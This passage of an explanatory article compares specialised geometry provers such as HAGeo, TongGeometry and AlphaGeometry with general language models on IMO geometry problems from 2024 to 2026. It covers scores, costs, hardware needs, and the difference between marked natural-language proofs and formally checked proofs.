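HAGeo and random point selection can be compared more directly because both use the same engine. Giving random selection four times as many attempts solved only 14 more problems, while switching to HAGeo's rules solved 59 more with no extra attempts. On the 65 problems rated 5 or above, HAGeo eventually solved nine and random selection three. Choosing good points matters on harder problems, even though it made little difference on most of IMO-AG-30.

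But good guidance doesn't require training. *GenesisGeo* reports that a prover with a trained model solved 278 of the same 409 problems, which is between HAGeo's two totals. On IMO-AG-30 it solved 29, one more than HAGeo. The computing budgets differ, so these scores don't establish which program is better, but they show no large advantage for the trained one. TongGeometry has no published score on HAGeo-409. A clear lead over HAGeo there would be better evidence for its models than another perfect score on the 30 IMO problems.

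### General language models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's general language models, which have no geometry engine. Neither GPT-4o nor o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved any of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. On MO-TG-225, GPT-4o solved two problems and o1-preview solved six.

Zhang and colleagues graded even those few solutions generously. When asked to prove a well-known theorem, such as the one about the Euler line, the models often assumed the theorem and applied it, and the researchers accepted these answers as correct. On other problems, the models made logical errors and relied on invented intermediate results.

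The language models worked from the original contest wording and the provers from formal translations, so their tasks differed slightly. The scores were so low that this difference hardly mattered, and they are now only of historical interest.

### The geometry problem of 2025

In July 2025, general models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO, enough for gold, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). They solved five of the six problems, including Problem 2, the geometry problem. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that neither model used tools or had internet access. But Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on IMO questions.

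These were experimental systems. Models already open to the public scored below 40% on the same paper, as *MathArena* (2025) reports.

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives the geometry problem a difficulty rating of 20, compared with 50 for the hardest problem that year. It calls the problem a "total grind" for people and says that the models ground through it too. AlphaGeometry 2, Seed-Geometry and HAGeo had all solved it in 20 seconds or less, so the specialised provers were still well ahead on speed. But a general model could now write a complete geometry proof from the problem's ordinary wording.

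Problem 1, which mixed geometry with combinatorics, showed that the general models still had some trouble with figures. They needed paragraphs of algebra to establish something a person can see, that removing a line along one side of a triangular array of points leaves a smaller array of the same shape.

### The geometry problem of 2026

A year later, several general models earned full marks on all six problems. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026) names Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. RedNote says the organisers marked its answers and that the rules prohibited human intervention. Seven of the 666 contestants got full marks.

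The geometry problem was again Problem 2. In triangle ABC, M and N are the midpoints of AB and AC, and K and L are two points inside the triangle related by three angle equalities. Contestants had to prove that OM equals ON, where O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L.

Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) gives a solution that adds eight points. The first two are X, where BK meets AC, and Y, where CL meets AB. With these points, the three angle conditions become three circles, each through four known points. Chen then shows that E and F, the midpoints of BY and CX, lie on the circle through A, K and L. Finally, MA × ME equals NA × NF. Each product measures how far M or N is from the circle's centre, O, so the two points are equally far from O.

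This problem also shows that a formal translation can reveal part of a solution. The conditions on K and L involve both points at once, so a program that draws one point at a time can't place either of them first. The translator instead starts with X and Y, choosing X on AC, using the first circle to find Y, and using the other two to find L and K. But X and Y are the first idea in Chen's solution, and a general model working from the contest wording has to find such an idea by itself.

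Contestants found the problem hard. The American team came second overall but earned only 28 of 42 marks on it, with four members scoring 7 and two scoring 0, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026).

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) lists the marks that eight general models received on each problem. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran them without internet access.

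| Model | Mark on the geometry problem (out of 7) | Total (out of 42) | Price for all six problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2 | 30 | $1.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 2 | 16 | $0.23 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Median contestant | 1 | 16 | – |

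Under the all-or-nothing scoring used for AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry, only the first two models solved the geometry problem. Four others scored 30 marks or more, above the gold cutoff of 29, without fully proving it, so a gold-level total does not guarantee that a model can do olympiad geometry.

These marks are less reliable than official ones because Cline kept each model's best score on each problem from several attempts, and other language models did the marking. GMA News reports a test by the investor Deedy Das in which Kimi K3 scored 42 out of 42, seven more than in Cline's test. Either the model's answers varied between runs or the two tests applied different standards.

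General models can also attempt problems outside the specialised provers' languages. In Problem 4 of 2026, a game, one player cuts a paper triangle and the other discards a piece. The problem is about angles, but solving it requires a strategy, which AlphaGeometry's language can't express. Seven of Cline's eight models got full marks on it.

### Marked proofs and checked proofs

A natural-language proof is correct if a competent reader accepts every step, and the reader decides how much detail is enough. Chen's solution proves that K lies on a certain circle, then covers L with the word "similarly". An engine has to derive the result for both points. In TongGeometry's shorter proof of the 2024 problem, the first 32 of the 33 steps form 16 mirror-image pairs.

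Writing out a proof in full detail can take much more text and time in Lean, a general-purpose proof language. Axiom (2026), a company that builds a Lean prover, describes a proof that is obvious when stated informally but ran to 2,054 lines in Lean and took 518 minutes to generate.

In return, a computer can check every line of a formal proof. Computers cannot yet do this for a proof in ordinary English, so a person has to search the whole text for false statements. Epoch AI considers reliability the main achievement of 2025, because the general models had a single submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap.

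Specialised geometry provers fall between these two cases. A program makes every deduction, but it is large and can contain mistakes. Duan and colleagues reported the error in AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2020 IMO problem in December 2025, almost two years after DeepMind published the proof. They also had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand. Lean offers more protection because a small program checks the finished proof independently of the code that found it.

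The specialised provers also need less hardware than general language models. TongGeometry's two models need about 5 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, well within the 24 GB of an RTX 4090. HAGeo needs no graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Cline recommends for small local machines, has 284 billion parameters, which would take up about 142 GB even at half a byte each. It earned only four marks out of seven on the 2026 geometry problem.

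Price is a weaker reason to choose a specialised prover for someone willing to use a model over the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect run cost about 54 cents per problem and required no translation. Zhao and colleagues' InternGeometry combines a general model with a symbolic engine.
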